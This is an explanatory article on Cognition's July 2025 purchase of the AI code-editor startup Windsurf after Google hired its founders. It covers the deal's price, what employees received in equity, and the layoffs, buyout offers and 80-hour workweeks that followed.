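# Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf in July 2025

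## The two companies and the weekend of the sale

On 14 July 2025 Cognition, the San Francisco startup behind the AI coding agent Devin, signed an agreement to buy Windsurf, a startup that made a code editor with built-in AI. OpenAI had earlier tried to buy the whole company for $3 billion. Then, on 11 July, Google hired Windsurf's founders and research leaders and licensed the company's technology. Cognition got the product, the brand, the customers and most of the staff, at a price that neither company disclosed. It renamed the editor Devin Desktop in June 2026.

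### Windsurf and Cognition

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, classmates from MIT, founded Windsurf in 2021 as Exafunction. Its first business was making better use of GPUs, the chips that run deep learning, according to Windsurf's *The Next Chapter*, the post announcing its final name change. Mohan expected many firms to train their own models. By mid-2022 that looked unlikely, because an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 could beat such custom models at tasks like judging the sentiment of a text. As Mohan told it in AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating*, the team dropped the business over a weekend and started on an autocomplete tool for programmers, Codeium, which it shipped two months later. Codeium's only advantage over GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's competing assistant, was that it was free, and Mohan admitted that it was "materially worse".

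The company released its own editor, Windsurf, in November 2024. It renamed itself after the editor in April 2025, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. By July the company had more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annualized recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription revenue scaled up to a year. Lamba, in *Cognition AI to buy Windsurf, doubling down on AI-driven coding*, reported that the company had raised $243 million in total and had last been valued a year earlier, at $1.25 billion.

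Cognition was younger than Windsurf and had a higher valuation. Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded it in 2023. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and Wu, the chief executive, had won three. They showed Devin to the public in March 2024. A year later, a funding round of "hundreds of millions of dollars" reportedly doubled the company's valuation to $4 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The venture firm Founders Fund had invested in both companies.

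### One task, two tools

Windsurf made an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which a developer reads, writes, runs and reviews code. Cognition made Devin, an AI coding agent that takes a software task and plans, writes and tests the code with little supervision.

In Windsurf, the developer opens the project, finds the file that holds the form and starts typing a check. A feature called Tab proposes the rest of the line, and the developer accepts or corrects it. The developer can also ask Cascade, the editor's assistant, to write the check and a test, and read the changes as they appear. Then the developer runs the form, enters a bad address and sees the error message. The developer is present throughout the job, which may take ten minutes.

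With Devin, the developer writes a sentence or two in the team's Slack channel, tags Devin and does something else. Devin finds the form in its own copy of the code, writes the check and the test, runs them and sends back a pull request, which is a proposed change for the developer to review and approve.

Wu made a similar distinction in Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*. He said that an assistant in an IDE makes a person at the keyboard a little faster, whereas a team delegates whole tickets to Devin. He called Devin a junior engineer, good for simple fixes and for tedious work such as version upgrades. But Windsurf sold its editor as an "agentic IDE" and Cascade could already carry out several steps by itself, so the main difference between the two products was whether the developer stayed to watch.

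### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

News of a $3 billion sale to OpenAI leaked in early May 2025. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, Mohan promised a "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X the same day, but none came. It is unclear how close the two sides came to a deal. Several reports described an agreement to buy, but an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle only that an exclusivity period, which had kept Windsurf from pursuing other options, had begun in May and had expired.

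The usual explanation for the collapse of OpenAI's deal is that Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, a direct competitor, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its existing arrangement with OpenAI. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* gives this as part of the cause, while Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes*, which draws on an interview with Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business at the time, treats it as most of the cause.

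Windsurf lost an important supplier over its proposed sale to OpenAI, which never went through. In early June Anthropic, whose Claude models were then the favourites for coding, withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling to Windsurf, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) told free users that they could reach Claude only with their own access key, and warned other users of shortages. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to offer it as a substitute. A few days later Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also pointed to a shortage of computing power.

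On Friday 11 July, Google hired Mohan, Chen and some of Windsurf's research and development staff for its DeepMind unit, and took a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology. It bought no shares. Silicon Valley calls this a reverse acquihire, in which a large company hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) attributes the figure to unnamed people and reports that Google declined to comment on it. The source behind Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* described all of the money as licence fees, but the research firm Sacra estimates that half went to Windsurf's investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired.

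The next sale was possible because the license was non-exclusive. Windsurf still owned its technology and could keep using it, license it to others or sell it outright.

### What the departures left behind

Windsurf had about 250 staff before that Friday. According to Sacra, roughly 40 of them went to Google, which would leave a little over 200. Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025) gives about 250 as the number left out, but that appears to be the size of the whole company. Wang immediately became interim chief executive, and Graham Moreno, who had run global sales, became president.

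In its public statement that day, Windsurf presented the change as a decision to focus on business customers and said most of the team would keep building the product. This explanation had some basis, since revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter, by the company's own count, and hundreds of thousands of people used the editor daily.

But both new leaders came from the commercial side, and rivals were improving their own code editors month by month. A business choosing a code editor wants to know who will be developing it next year, and Windsurf no longer had a good answer. Its remaining engineers had just watched the founders leave for Google and had good reason to consider other jobs. Departures among customers could prompt departures among engineers, and vice versa, and revenue of $82 million a year would not have lasted long if both groups had started to leave. Outsiders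 criticized the founders harshly. In Fortune, Spenser Skates, chief executive of the software company Amplitude, compared the episode to the captain's flight from the capsized cruise ship Costa Concordia.

### Friday evening to Monday morning

Wang called an emergency meeting of the whole company on Friday. He later told Axios that "people were crying" and that the meeting was the lowest point of the affair. After the meeting, he spent about 24 hours on the phone almost nonstop, according to TBPN Digest's *Scott Wu and Jeff Wang on closing the Cognition-Windsurf deal* (2025), which summarizes a joint interview with the two chief executives that Monday.

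Wu told Stripe that his team heard about the Google deal when everyone else did and contacted Windsurf cold that evening. Russell Kaplan, Cognition's president, wrote on X that the first call came after 5 p.m. on Friday. Garfinkle had published the news at 4:33 p.m. in New York, or 1:33 p.m. in California. If Kaplan meant California time, Cognition called more than three hours after the news came out.

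*Cognition CEO Scott Wu on Acquiring Windsurf*, Video Highlight's summary of a podcast interview that Wu gave the same week, reports that the first conversations were about a possible partnership. It also lists carrying on alone and raising new venture capital as ways Windsurf could have avoided a sale. Wu argued that any deal had to be ready by Monday because customers and competitors were waiting to see what would happen to Windsurf.

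Wang spoke with several other AI companies and developers of large models before settling on Cognition, though the summary in TBPN Digest doesn't name them or say whether any made an offer. In *The Next Chapter*, his note to staff (which shares its title with the earlier post about the company's name), Wang called Windsurf's options "excellent". A chief executive would write that to a shaken workforce in any case, so it is weak evidence of a bidding contest.

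The two sides met in person on Saturday and shook hands on a deal. Accounts differ slightly on when the paperwork was prepared. According to the joint interview, Wu arrived at the meeting with papers ready to sign. Wu told Stripe that the lawyers did their work later, in an all-night session on Sunday. These accounts can both be true if Saturday's papers were an outline and Sunday's were the full contract. The deal involved a lot of legal work. Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised Windsurf, credited at least seventeen of its lawyers, including specialists in tax, employee pay and antitrust.

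Wu puts the signing at 9:00 on Monday morning. TBPN Digest reports that the last signatures came one to two hours before the public announcement. About 64 hours passed between Kaplan's first call and the signing time Wu gives, though leaders of both companies have spoken of 72 hours. The companies signed a definitive agreement, the binding contract that comes before a sale is completed, so descriptions of the deal as having "closed" that weekend are imprecise.

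Wang announced the sale to Windsurf's employees at a second company meeting on Monday, and they applauded for several minutes, he told Axios. In a written note, he said of the week before that "we lost our founders and our research team." Cognition's Wu published a blog post with Windsurf's user and revenue figures. The Windsurf team would keep working as before for the time being, he wrote in the post, SiliconANGLE reported.

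### Why each side said it wanted the deal

Wu argued that each company had what the other lacked. He told Stripe that Google had taken Windsurf's core research and product engineers but left "all the other functions" intact, while Cognition had built a strong engineering team but fallen behind on everything else. Windsurf still had people in sales, marketing, finance and customer deployment. Since February 2025 it had also sold entirely through partner firms, and Wang said in the joint interview that some were already closing seven-figure deals. Cognition could sell Devin through the same partners. Wu told people who thought Cognition was buying a husk that Windsurf was a treasure chest, in the words of Video Highlight's summary.

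The other argument for the acquisition was that a developer could plan a job in Windsurf's IDE, hand parts of it to several copies of Devin and review the results in the same window. The companies also wouldn't have to drop either product.

Cognition's engineers were its first attraction for Windsurf. Wang called them "the best engineering team in the space" in the announcement video, which VentureBeat quoted, and told his own staff that they were the only team Windsurf had been scared of. The second attraction was Cognition's finances. Wang cited the more than $300 million it had raised, its $4 billion valuation and its strong balance sheet.

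All of this comes from the two companies, which were addressing customers and employees they badly needed to keep. The claim that each company lacked what the other had is the most believable part, because it required both chief executives to admit a weakness in public and because it fits what Google took. Wu's confidence in the value of what Cognition was buying deserves more caution. He conceded that there had been no time for thorough checks on the business, but said Cognition already understood it well enough. Wang treated the loss of the researchers as a blow in July, but by August he was telling Axios that their work had been "very expensive" and that a company without its own models could use whichever was best value.

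The third benefit for Windsurf was renewed direct access to Claude. "And of course, we're friends with Anthropic again," Wang said in the announcement video. On 16 July Windsurf gave all paying users direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which was newer than the models it had lost in June and which users had previously needed their own key to use. Anthropic's main stated objection had been to OpenAI, and it no longer applied once OpenAI's offer lapsed. Cognition may therefore have had less to do with the change than the timing suggests, though a settled owner may well have helped. Wang told Axios that the June cut-off happened because Anthropic had looked at Windsurf differently, thinking "we were with OpenAI".

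## What Cognition bought and what employees were promised

The agreement covered Windsurf's intellectual property, product, trademark and brand, business and people, according to Cognition's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025). Windsurf's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini, published nearly the same list and wrote that the sale "brings the full Windsurf team to Cognition". By then the team consisted of the little over 200 people Google had not hired.

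### What changed hands

Windsurf had $82 million in ARR, more than 350 enterprise customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users, according to figures Wu published on the day of the sale, reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). The figures describe Windsurf before its customers had time to react to the founders' departure. Individual developers also bought subscriptions, so enterprise customers paid less than about $234,000 a year on average. ARR doesn't account for costs, and Windsurf paid Anthropic and others for the models that ran some of its features.

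The legal form of the purchase is less clear. AIwire (2025) cites unnamed industry insiders who suggest that Cognition bought assets and not the company. In an asset purchase, the buyer picks the code, contracts and trademarks it wants, and the old company keeps the rest, often including its debts. A buyer of shares gets the whole company, including its debts and cash. Windsurf's legal entity was Exafunction Inc., and neither law firm's notice makes clear whether Cognition acquired it. Both law firms include intellectual property in the sale, but AIwire leaves it off its list of what Cognition took and mentions it only as something licensed to Google.

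Google's reverse acquihire had left Windsurf's customers, sales staff and brand behind. In *Windsurf's Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* (Dotan and Newcomer, 2025), a senior Silicon Valley lawyer said such deals appeal to buyers because they get the know-how without "the legacy that comes with the company". Cognition wanted that legacy, especially the sales and marketing teams, because it had fallen behind in both areas.

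Cognition now owns technology that Google also has a licence to use. A buyer normally takes technology subject to its existing licences, so Cognition can't stop Google from using it. If the licence covers the code behind Tab, Windsurf's autocomplete feature, Google could use that code in its own editor to compete with Windsurf, and Cognition would have no grounds to object. Google also couldn't stop Cognition from selling Tab or licensing it to Microsoft.

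Neither side has published the licence, so outsiders don't know which parts of the technology it covers, how long it lasts or whether Google gets later improvements. The shared rights probably hurt Cognition less than the loss of the researchers did, since Google had hired many of the people who would have written the next version.

### The price

Neither company disclosed the price or how it was split between cash and Cognition stock. The 20VC podcast's page for its Wu interview called the purchase a "$220M Windsurf deal". Wu's appearance makes the figure somewhat more credible, but the page doesn't attribute it to him. SaaStr, in its write-up of a joint episode with 20VC, gives about $220 million "after taxes". That figure probably came from the same podcast, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. "After taxes" is also an odd way to state a purchase price, and the sum before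 tax may have been higher. More than a year later, Huxiu's *95后和00后组队，拿下3200亿估值* (2026), a Chinese profile of Cognition, gave the price only as under $300 million.

SaaStr also lists $100 million in cash among the things Cognition acquired, again without a source. If that is right, Cognition paid about $120 million for the business after subtracting the cash. It would also count against AIwire's version, because a buyer of selected assets seldom includes cash among them.

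| | Price | Price divided by $82 million ARR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer for the whole company | $3,000 million | about 37 |
| Cognition's purchase, at the podcast's figure | $220 million | about 2.7 |
| Cognition's purchase, minus the reported cash | $120 million | about 1.5 |

The two prices were for different things, so the gap between 37 and 2.7 times ARR doesn't show that Windsurf's value collapsed over one weekend. OpenAI would have got the founders, the researchers and technology not yet licensed to Google. Its offer, which never led to a completed purchase, dates from the spring. Windsurf's ARR was presumably lower then, since enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter, so the true multiple was probably above 37.

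A fairer comparison with OpenAI's offer combines the two July deals. Google's $2.4 billion and Cognition's $220 million total $2.62 billion, about 13% less than OpenAI had offered. This sum is rough because, as ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* notes, Google's figure covers pay for the people it hired as well as licence fees. Still, it suggests that the buyers attributed most of Windsurf's value to the licence and the roughly 40 people Google hired.

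Windsurf was also selling from a weak position. Dotan and Newcomer heard that Windsurf employees had approached two other AI startups over the weekend about a purchase, and the startups' chief executives both declined to discuss it. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's description of the company's options as "excellent".

There is no public completion date either. Both law firms recorded only the signing of the agreement. US law requires the parties to certain mergers to notify the government and wait before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025) lists the deals for which the authorities cut the wait short in July and August 2025, and neither Cognition nor Exafunction is on it. Their absence rules out little, because they may have waited the full period or may not have needed to give notice. But The Information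 reported that Cognition was cutting jobs in the Windsurf team within three weeks, so in practice it seems to have been in control by then.

### Who received Google's money

Sacra estimates that half of Google's $2.4 billion went to Windsurf's investors and half to the people Google hired, but this doesn't establish what the other employees got. In *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, written the day after the deal, Peter Walker (2025) explained how they could have missed out. Walker runs the research team at Carta, which keeps share records for startups.

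In Walker's account, Google pays the licence fee to Windsurf, which passes it on to its shareholders as a dividend. Most employees of a young startup probably hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Options vest gradually, usually over four years, and none vest before the cliff, which usually comes after one year. Employees become shareholders only when they exercise their vested options by paying for the shares. Someone who joined Windsurf in October 2024 would have had no vested options in July 2025, and so no shares that could earn a dividend.

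An ordinary acquisition might have helped employees with unvested options. Walker wrote that most option agreements speed up vesting when another company buys the startup, and Google had structured its deal so that it was not a purchase. He may overstate how common faster vesting is, because buyers often replace unvested options with their own and let them continue vesting. Employees still keep a claim on something in either case, but under the Google deal their claim was on a company that had just lost its founders and paid out much of the proceeds.

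The next day Walker posted an update, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*. Walker wrote, based on a post on X by Jordi Hays, that vested employees would apparently be paid for their shares, but said the details weren't clear. Other employees' position remained uncertain, and Walker believed most of the staff had not yet reached the one-year vesting cliff.

Later reports were more direct. According to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*, people who had joined in the past year reportedly received nothing from the deal. Pavilion, a membership organisation for business executives, said the same of their options, but its article relies on Walker for part of its explanation. The claim is plausible because the usual vesting rules would produce this result, but it may rest on fewer original sources than the number of articles suggests.

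Prem Qu Nair, Windsurf's second employee, had worked there for more than three and a half years, well past any normal vesting cliff. According to Business Today's *'I was given an offer that would explode same day'* (2025), Nair said that his payout was only 1% of what his stake had been worth and that he was given an offer that expired the same day. He said this as he joined Cognition, so he was not a neutral source, and his case can't represent everyone's. But his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that vested staff simply got their share.

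### Whether the founders owed them more

Walker at first thought it "beyond crass" to take a comfortable job at Google while employees lost out. He softened this view when he heard that vested staff would get something, but remained uneasy. A speaker quoted by Pavilion called the move "a founder deserting his team".

Danco (2025), in *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle*, was more worried about other startups. He said he had no inside information. In his telling, the founders and a few senior people left for large pay packages, while Google's fee for a vaguely defined licence went to investors and longer-serving staff. An engineer who takes a lower salary in return for options is betting that the founders can get rich only if the options pay off too. If founders can get paid through a job offer and investors through a dividend, options become a much worse bet, even at companies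 that have never dealt with Google.

Some defenders whom Walker respected thought the whole thing was a "nothing burger" and that employees would do well alongside the investors, though Nair's account and the reports about recent hires are evidence against this. Another, Sam Jacobs of Pavilion, said that someone making a billion dollars can afford to look after people, but asked whether anyone should expect it. That is a fair question in contract terms, since an employee who hadn't reached the vesting cliff had no vested options and presumably knew the terms when they joined.

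On the SaaStr episode, one speaker blamed the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that companies use these awkward structures because regulators have made ordinary acquisitions slow and risky, and that employees get hurt as a side effect. Dotan and Newcomer think speed is also a reason. A licence and job offers let a buyer put a new team to work within days, which companies competing for AI researchers would want under any regulator. Antitrust policy can explain why Google took a licence, but it doesn't explain how Windsurf divided the money. Windsurf could have paid its newest employees a bonus out of the proceeds.

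The reported $100 million in cash is the better defence of the founders. Walker had wondered whether the remaining staff would split what was left and close the company. Shared equally among 200 people, $100 million comes to $500,000 each, before taxes, debts and any claims by other shareholders. If the founders kept that much in the company on purpose, they did not leave their staff with nothing. They deserve less credit for the sale to Cognition, which Wang and Wu arranged after the founders had gone.

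### Wu's three promises

Cognition addressed the anger directly in a memo of 14 July, in which Wu made three promises to Windsurf's employees. The company published the memo on its blog, and Wilson Sonsini's notice refers readers to it.

Wu promised that all Windsurf employees would share financially in the deal. This mattered most to recent hires, who had reportedly received nothing from Google's money. Wu gave no amounts, and "financially" could mean cash, shares or both. The Decoder's *Cognition AI has acquired rival Windsurf* reported that staff with equity would get early payouts and that others would get partial ownership stakes. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* differs slightly, describing the company as awarding equity to all employees.

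Wu also promised to waive vesting cliffs, so that employees with less than a year at Windsurf would get credit for their time there, and to accelerate vesting fully "for their work to date".

The last phrase could mean two very different things. For example, a hypothetical employee might have joined eight months before the sale with a grant of 48,000 options, vesting over four years at 1,000 a month.

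| Rule | Options vested after eight months |
|---|---|
| Ordinary one-year cliff | 0 |
| Time served counts | 8,000 |
| The whole grant vests | 48,000 |

"Fully accelerated vesting" by itself would normally mean 48,000. But "for their work to date" points to 8,000, because the employee hasn't done the other 40 months of work. Either reading leaves one of the promises with little or no effect, so that test can't settle which is right. If the whole grant vests, there is no need to waive the cliff. If only time served counts, waiving the cliff already produces the 8,000, and the promise of acceleration adds almost nothing.

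The smaller number is more likely. Wu would have had no reason to add the limiting phrase if he meant the entire grant, and a buyer that wants employees to stay has good reason to leave some of their equity unvested. The Decoder's mention of "partial" stakes also fits this reading, though loosely. Maginative's summary mentions accelerated vesting but omits the limit, so the promise sounds more generous than it does in Wu's wording. Only the employees' agreements could settle the question, and those are private.

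Vested options can still be worth very little. Suppose the hypothetical employee's exercise price is $2 a share. If the sale pays $5 a share, 8,000 options bring a gain of $24,000, and 48,000 bring $144,000. If the sale pays $2 or less, the options are worth nothing in either case.

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Windsurf had raised $243 million, so if investors still had a claim to all of it, a $220 million sale would have gone entirely to them, and employees would have gained nothing from accelerated vesting. Google's money had probably satisfied some or all of those claims already, but the terms aren't public. For a recent hire, Wu's general promise of a financial share may have been worth more than either promise about vesting, because Cognition could keep that promise even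 if Windsurf's ordinary shares were worthless.

Cognition's valuation rose from $4 billion at the time of the sale to $48 billion in September 2026, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Anyone who received Cognition shares and kept them would have done far better than someone who took the same value in cash.

Wang told Axios in August that the sale had preserved jobs and compensation. But by then Cognition had laid off 30 Windsurf employees and offered the rest money to resign. On the likelier reading of Wu's promise, the hypothetical employee's other 40,000 options were also still unearned.

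## Layoffs, buyout offers and the 80-hour week

On Friday 1 August 2025, eighteen days after signing the deal, Cognition laid off 30 members of the Windsurf team. By the following Tuesday it had offered the others nine months' salary if they resigned, and given them until Sunday 10 August to decide. The Information broke the news after seeing the email with the offer.

Cognition expected employees who stayed to work six days and at least 80 hours a week, or more than 13 hours a day. *‘We Don’t Believe in Work-Life Balance’* (Shibu, 2025) takes its title from an email by Wu, who added that his staff cared too deeply about their mission of building the future of software engineering to separate it from the rest of their lives.

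After the email leaked, Wu defended it on X. He wrote that Cognition had "an extreme performance culture" and told applicants so before hiring them. He said staff were routinely in the office through the weekend and many "literally live where we work". He also acknowledged that people who had joined Windsurf hadn't expected to end up at Cognition.

### How many people, and what they got

It is unclear whether the 30 people laid off were among the 200 usually said to have received the buyout offer. The Information wrote that Cognition made the offer to "the roughly 200 employees it acquired", which could be the number before or after the layoffs. Shibu describes a "remaining 200-person group", which would put the original team at about 230. TBPN Digest's *Cognition integrates Windsurf acquisition with performance-first culture offer* (2025), a summary of a talk show's news segment, reports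 that Cognition laid off 30 of 200.

Windsurf had about 210 people left after Google hired 40, so the total probably includes the 30 people Cognition laid off, which leaves about 180 after the layoffs. If the team had numbered 230, Google would have hired only about 20 people. On any of these counts, Cognition laid off between 13% and 15% of the people it had just taken on.

The offer's value depended more on its equity terms. Wu's July memo suggested that employees would keep only the options they had already earned, but two other accounts contradict that reading. TBPN Digest reports that Cognition vested the full four-year grants of all acquired employees, including those with less than a year's service. YesPress' online profile *Jeff Wang* quotes Wang telling staff in July that they would get a year of vesting and "years two, three, and four as well".

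Neither source is strong, but both are specific and they agree, so full vesting looks more likely than the memo's wording alone suggests. With full vesting, the hypothetical employee with 48,000 options would have kept all of them, not just the 8,000 earned in eight months.

TBPN Digest is inconsistent about whether full vesting was part of the buyout offer. Its opening points list vesting among the terms for people who resigned, but according to the text below, everyone received it and those who resigned also got nine months' salary. The second version fits better with what Wang said in July and with his August interview with Axios, in which he defended the offer by citing nine months of pay and health care but didn't mention equity. If everyone's options had already vested, employees could resign without giving up Windsurf equity, so it gave them no reason to stay. Cognition has not published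 what new shares, if any, it granted to those who stayed.

The terms for the 30 people laid off and their job titles are not public. Wu's explanation about culture accounts for the buyout offer, but not for why Cognition dismissed 30 people before asking whether they would accept the hours. Duplicate jobs are the usual reason for layoffs after a merger, yet Wang told Axios that "the teams didn't really overlap."

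### What employees could refuse

In a layoff, the employer ends the job and the employee has no say. A buyout offer is voluntary, because an employee who turns it down keeps the job. A change in working conditions falls between the two. The employer sets the new terms, and an employee who dislikes them can usually object only by leaving.

Within about a week, Cognition laid off 30 Windsurf employees and gave the rest a choice between taking a buyout and staying to work 80-hour weeks. They could not stay on their old terms. It isn't known whether Cognition would have dismissed someone who stayed and worked 50 hours.

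For a hypothetical employee earning $200,000 a year, the buyout offer would be worth $150,000. If that employee worked 40 hours a week before the sale, staying and working 80 hours on the same salary would cut their hourly pay from about $96 to $48.

| Over the next nine months | Pay from Cognition | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Resign | $150,000 | 0 |
| Stay on the old terms (not offered) | $150,000 | 1,560 |
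| Stay on the new terms | $150,000 | 3,120 |

An employee who resigned and found a similar job after three months would have $100,000 more than one who stayed. Starting from a 40-hour week probably exaggerates the change, since few startups keep to one. For someone already working 55 hours a week, hourly pay would fall from $70 to $48 at 80 hours.

The offer was generous by ordinary standards. Shibu, citing CNBC, puts a typical buyout at four weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. Under that formula, someone with two years at Windsurf would get six weeks' pay, or about $23,000 on the same salary.

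The financial case for staying rested on equity. The hypothetical employee would need another $200,000 a year, presumably in Cognition shares, to earn the old hourly rate for the extra 40 hours a week. Anyone who received a decent number of shares at the $4 billion valuation and kept them has probably done much better than that, because Cognition (2026) announced a valuation of $78 billion in December. But employees had to decide in August 2025, when Cognition's latest big bet was Windsurf, whose founders had just left.

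### Whether Cognition wanted the people

TechCrunch read the August events as a sign that Cognition had bought Windsurf for its technology, not its talent. It inferred that Cognition can't have valued the employees much, because the company had laid off 30 of them and offered to pay all the others to leave.

Cognition's conduct isn't in dispute, and a company desperate to keep every engineer wouldn't have acted this way, but the offer was an expensive way to get rid of people. If 180 employees earned $200,000 each and all of them accepted, Cognition would have owed $27 million, about an eighth of the $220 million it reportedly paid for Windsurf. Laying them all off on the typical terms for two years' service would have cost around $4 million. Wu also wrote that Cognition would "lose some strong talent", according to TBPN Digest, which suggests he saw the departures as a loss.

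Wu admitted to Stripe that Cognition had fallen behind in areas other than engineering, which also fits poorly with the idea that it mainly wanted Windsurf's technology. Windsurf's largest group of non-engineers may have been in sales. Sacra's *Windsurf Top-Down Enterprise Wedge* reports that Windsurf's go-to-market team, the people who sell and market the product, grew from 3 to 75 between February 2024 and April 2025. If most of them were still there in July, they made up about a third of the staff Cognition took on. Google could also use Windsurf's technology.

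SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September Wu called the combination of Devin with Windsurf's IDE and its "scaled GTM machine" (go-to-market) a "massive unlock". Wu was announcing a funding round and had reason to praise the purchase, but he credited both the product and the people selling it.

TechCrunch's charge is therefore wrong about the sales team. It may be right about some of the engineers, since Cognition already had engineers it considered better and Google had hired the ones behind much of Windsurf's research. A list of the 30 jobs would largely settle this, but Cognition hasn't released one.

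### Whether Cognition broke its word

Storyboard18's *After acquisition, Cognition hits reset at Windsurf with layoffs and buyout offers* (2025) described the events as a sharp shift from an earlier promise "to retain and reward the entire team". Wu appears to have promised only to reward the team. In his July memo, he made commitments about money and vesting but did not guarantee anyone a job. If the accounts of full vesting are right, Cognition was more generous on equity than the memo's wording required.

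In July, though, American Bazaar quoted Wu promising that new employees would be "treated the same way as existing employees with transparency, fairness, and deep respect". He also wrote that there was "only one boat" and that everyone was in it together. Staff who had lost their founders three days earlier could reasonably have taken this to mean that their jobs were safe, and Wu surely knew that it would reassure them.

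Cognition's promise of equal treatment is harder to reconcile with what it did in August than its promises about money. It partly kept the promise by asking Windsurf's staff to work the same hours as its own. But unlike Windsurf's staff, Cognition's own staff had heard about those hours before they accepted their jobs. There is also no report that Cognition laid off anyone from its original team that week. Cognition had never explicitly promised continued employment, but its assurance that there was "only one boat" did little for the 30 people it laid off.

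Wu's defence was that Windsurf's employees hadn't chosen Cognition and deserved to know what it expected before they committed themselves. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he also thought a team would suffer constant friction if some people worked through the weekend and others wanted a more balanced life. He preferred to separate the two groups at once, with a large payment for those who left, rather than let resentment build over a year.

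This is a good argument for telling people early, and it applied just as well on 14 July. Wu knew how Cognition worked when he signed the contract, but he wrote that day that the Windsurf team would carry on as before for the time being. That lasted about three weeks. Cognition badly needed calm in July, and a warning about 80-hour weeks might have led many people to resign. Because of the delay, employees celebrated the sale without knowing one of its most important terms. It probably didn't cost them much money, since anyone who resigned in July would have left without nine months' pay.

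Wang defended the policy too. He told Axios that AI coding was "the most competitive industry within the most competitive industry" and that Windsurf needed to return to a startup mentality to beat much richer rivals. "We want to make sure this is what you sign up for," he said. The remark leaves out that Windsurf's staff had signed up for a different company. Wang now worked for Wu and could hardly have criticized the policy in public.

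### Hours at other AI startups

Cognition's hours were extreme but not unique. Orosz (2025), in *Crazy-hours culture at AI startups*, a newsletter article on the software industry, compares them with "996", the Chinese tech schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Cognition asked for at least eight hours a week more than this 72-hour schedule, which Orosz notes China officially banned in 2021.

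In Orosz's other examples, the founder of Icon, which makes advertisements with AI, expected staff to work seven days a week, and Lovable, another AI coding company, warned of "long hours, high pace" in its job descriptions. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told its AI staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity". Orosz's evidence for Replit, xAI and CodeRabbit is posts by employees or executives about working late at night. These posts show that long hours had become something to boast about, but not how long people worked in a normal week. He gives weekly hours only for Cognition and Google.

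The fashion for long hours lasted into the next year. *This Startup CEO Works 7 Days a Week* (Shibu, 2026) profiled Nico Laqua of the startup Corgi, who kept a mattress at the office and expected staff to work every day, with a rest day "every now and then". Some AI companies rejected such schedules. Briefly's *The billion-dollar AI startup rejecting 996 hustle culture* quotes Wu's post as an example of the intensity that another startup had rejected.

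Unlike most of these companies, Cognition asked for long hours from people who had not applied to work there. A person who applies to Lovable can read the job description and look elsewhere. Windsurf's employees learned about the hours after their company had changed hands, and some had presumably arranged childcare or long commutes around their old jobs.

Orosz doubts that such hours work for long. Tired staff take more sick leave, get less done and quit, and the policy rules out good candidates who have families. He points out that Devin was among the AI tools that engineers mentioned least in his 2025 survey, despite Cognition's pride in its culture. That example is much less convincing now, given how fast the company has grown since. But the growth doesn't prove 80-hour weeks were a good idea, because demand was rising quickly for AI coding tools from companies with all sorts of schedules.

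He is more persuasive on why people accept the hours. Few would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays, but many would do it for one to three years if they expected to leave with $10 million. Orosz thought some of the Windsurf engineers who went to Google may have made that much. Their former colleagues at Cognition had just seen how large a payout could be and how easily a company's staff could miss out on it.

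### Who stayed

Cognition has never published how many employees accepted the buyout. Wang told Axios that he expected "the vast majority" to stay, but as an executive he had an interest in sounding confident.

GTMBA's *Why I’m Staying at Cognition*, written by a Windsurf salesperson after Cognition's September funding round, reports that the top performers all chose to stay, apparently meaning those in sales, and that people who "didn't want to lean in are no longer here". Friends had sent the writer shocked texts about Wu's email. The writer was less surprised, because selling Devin was much more complicated than selling Windsurf and the sales team had to work out a new approach from scratch.

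The employee's reasons for staying were mostly commercial: larger deals, strong colleagues and a company that had spent little of its investors' money. The post is cheerful but includes the lines "The job is hard. I'm exhausted." One enthusiastic employee's account can't represent 180 people, and those who left might describe the choice differently.

Wang was still at Cognition in June 2026. Messina's *RIP Windsurf* reproduces a post in which Wang announced his move from chief executive of Windsurf to Cognition's president of new enterprise. There is no public count of how many of his former colleagues had left by then.

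Cognition does not appear to have said in 2026 whether it still expects 80-hour weeks. Wu and Russell Kaplan discussed the company's young staff and rapid growth that year with the investor Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale's published outline, in *Scott Wu & Russell Kaplan on the New Era of Software Abundance*, includes a segment called "Never sleep while Devin is idling", but none on working hours.

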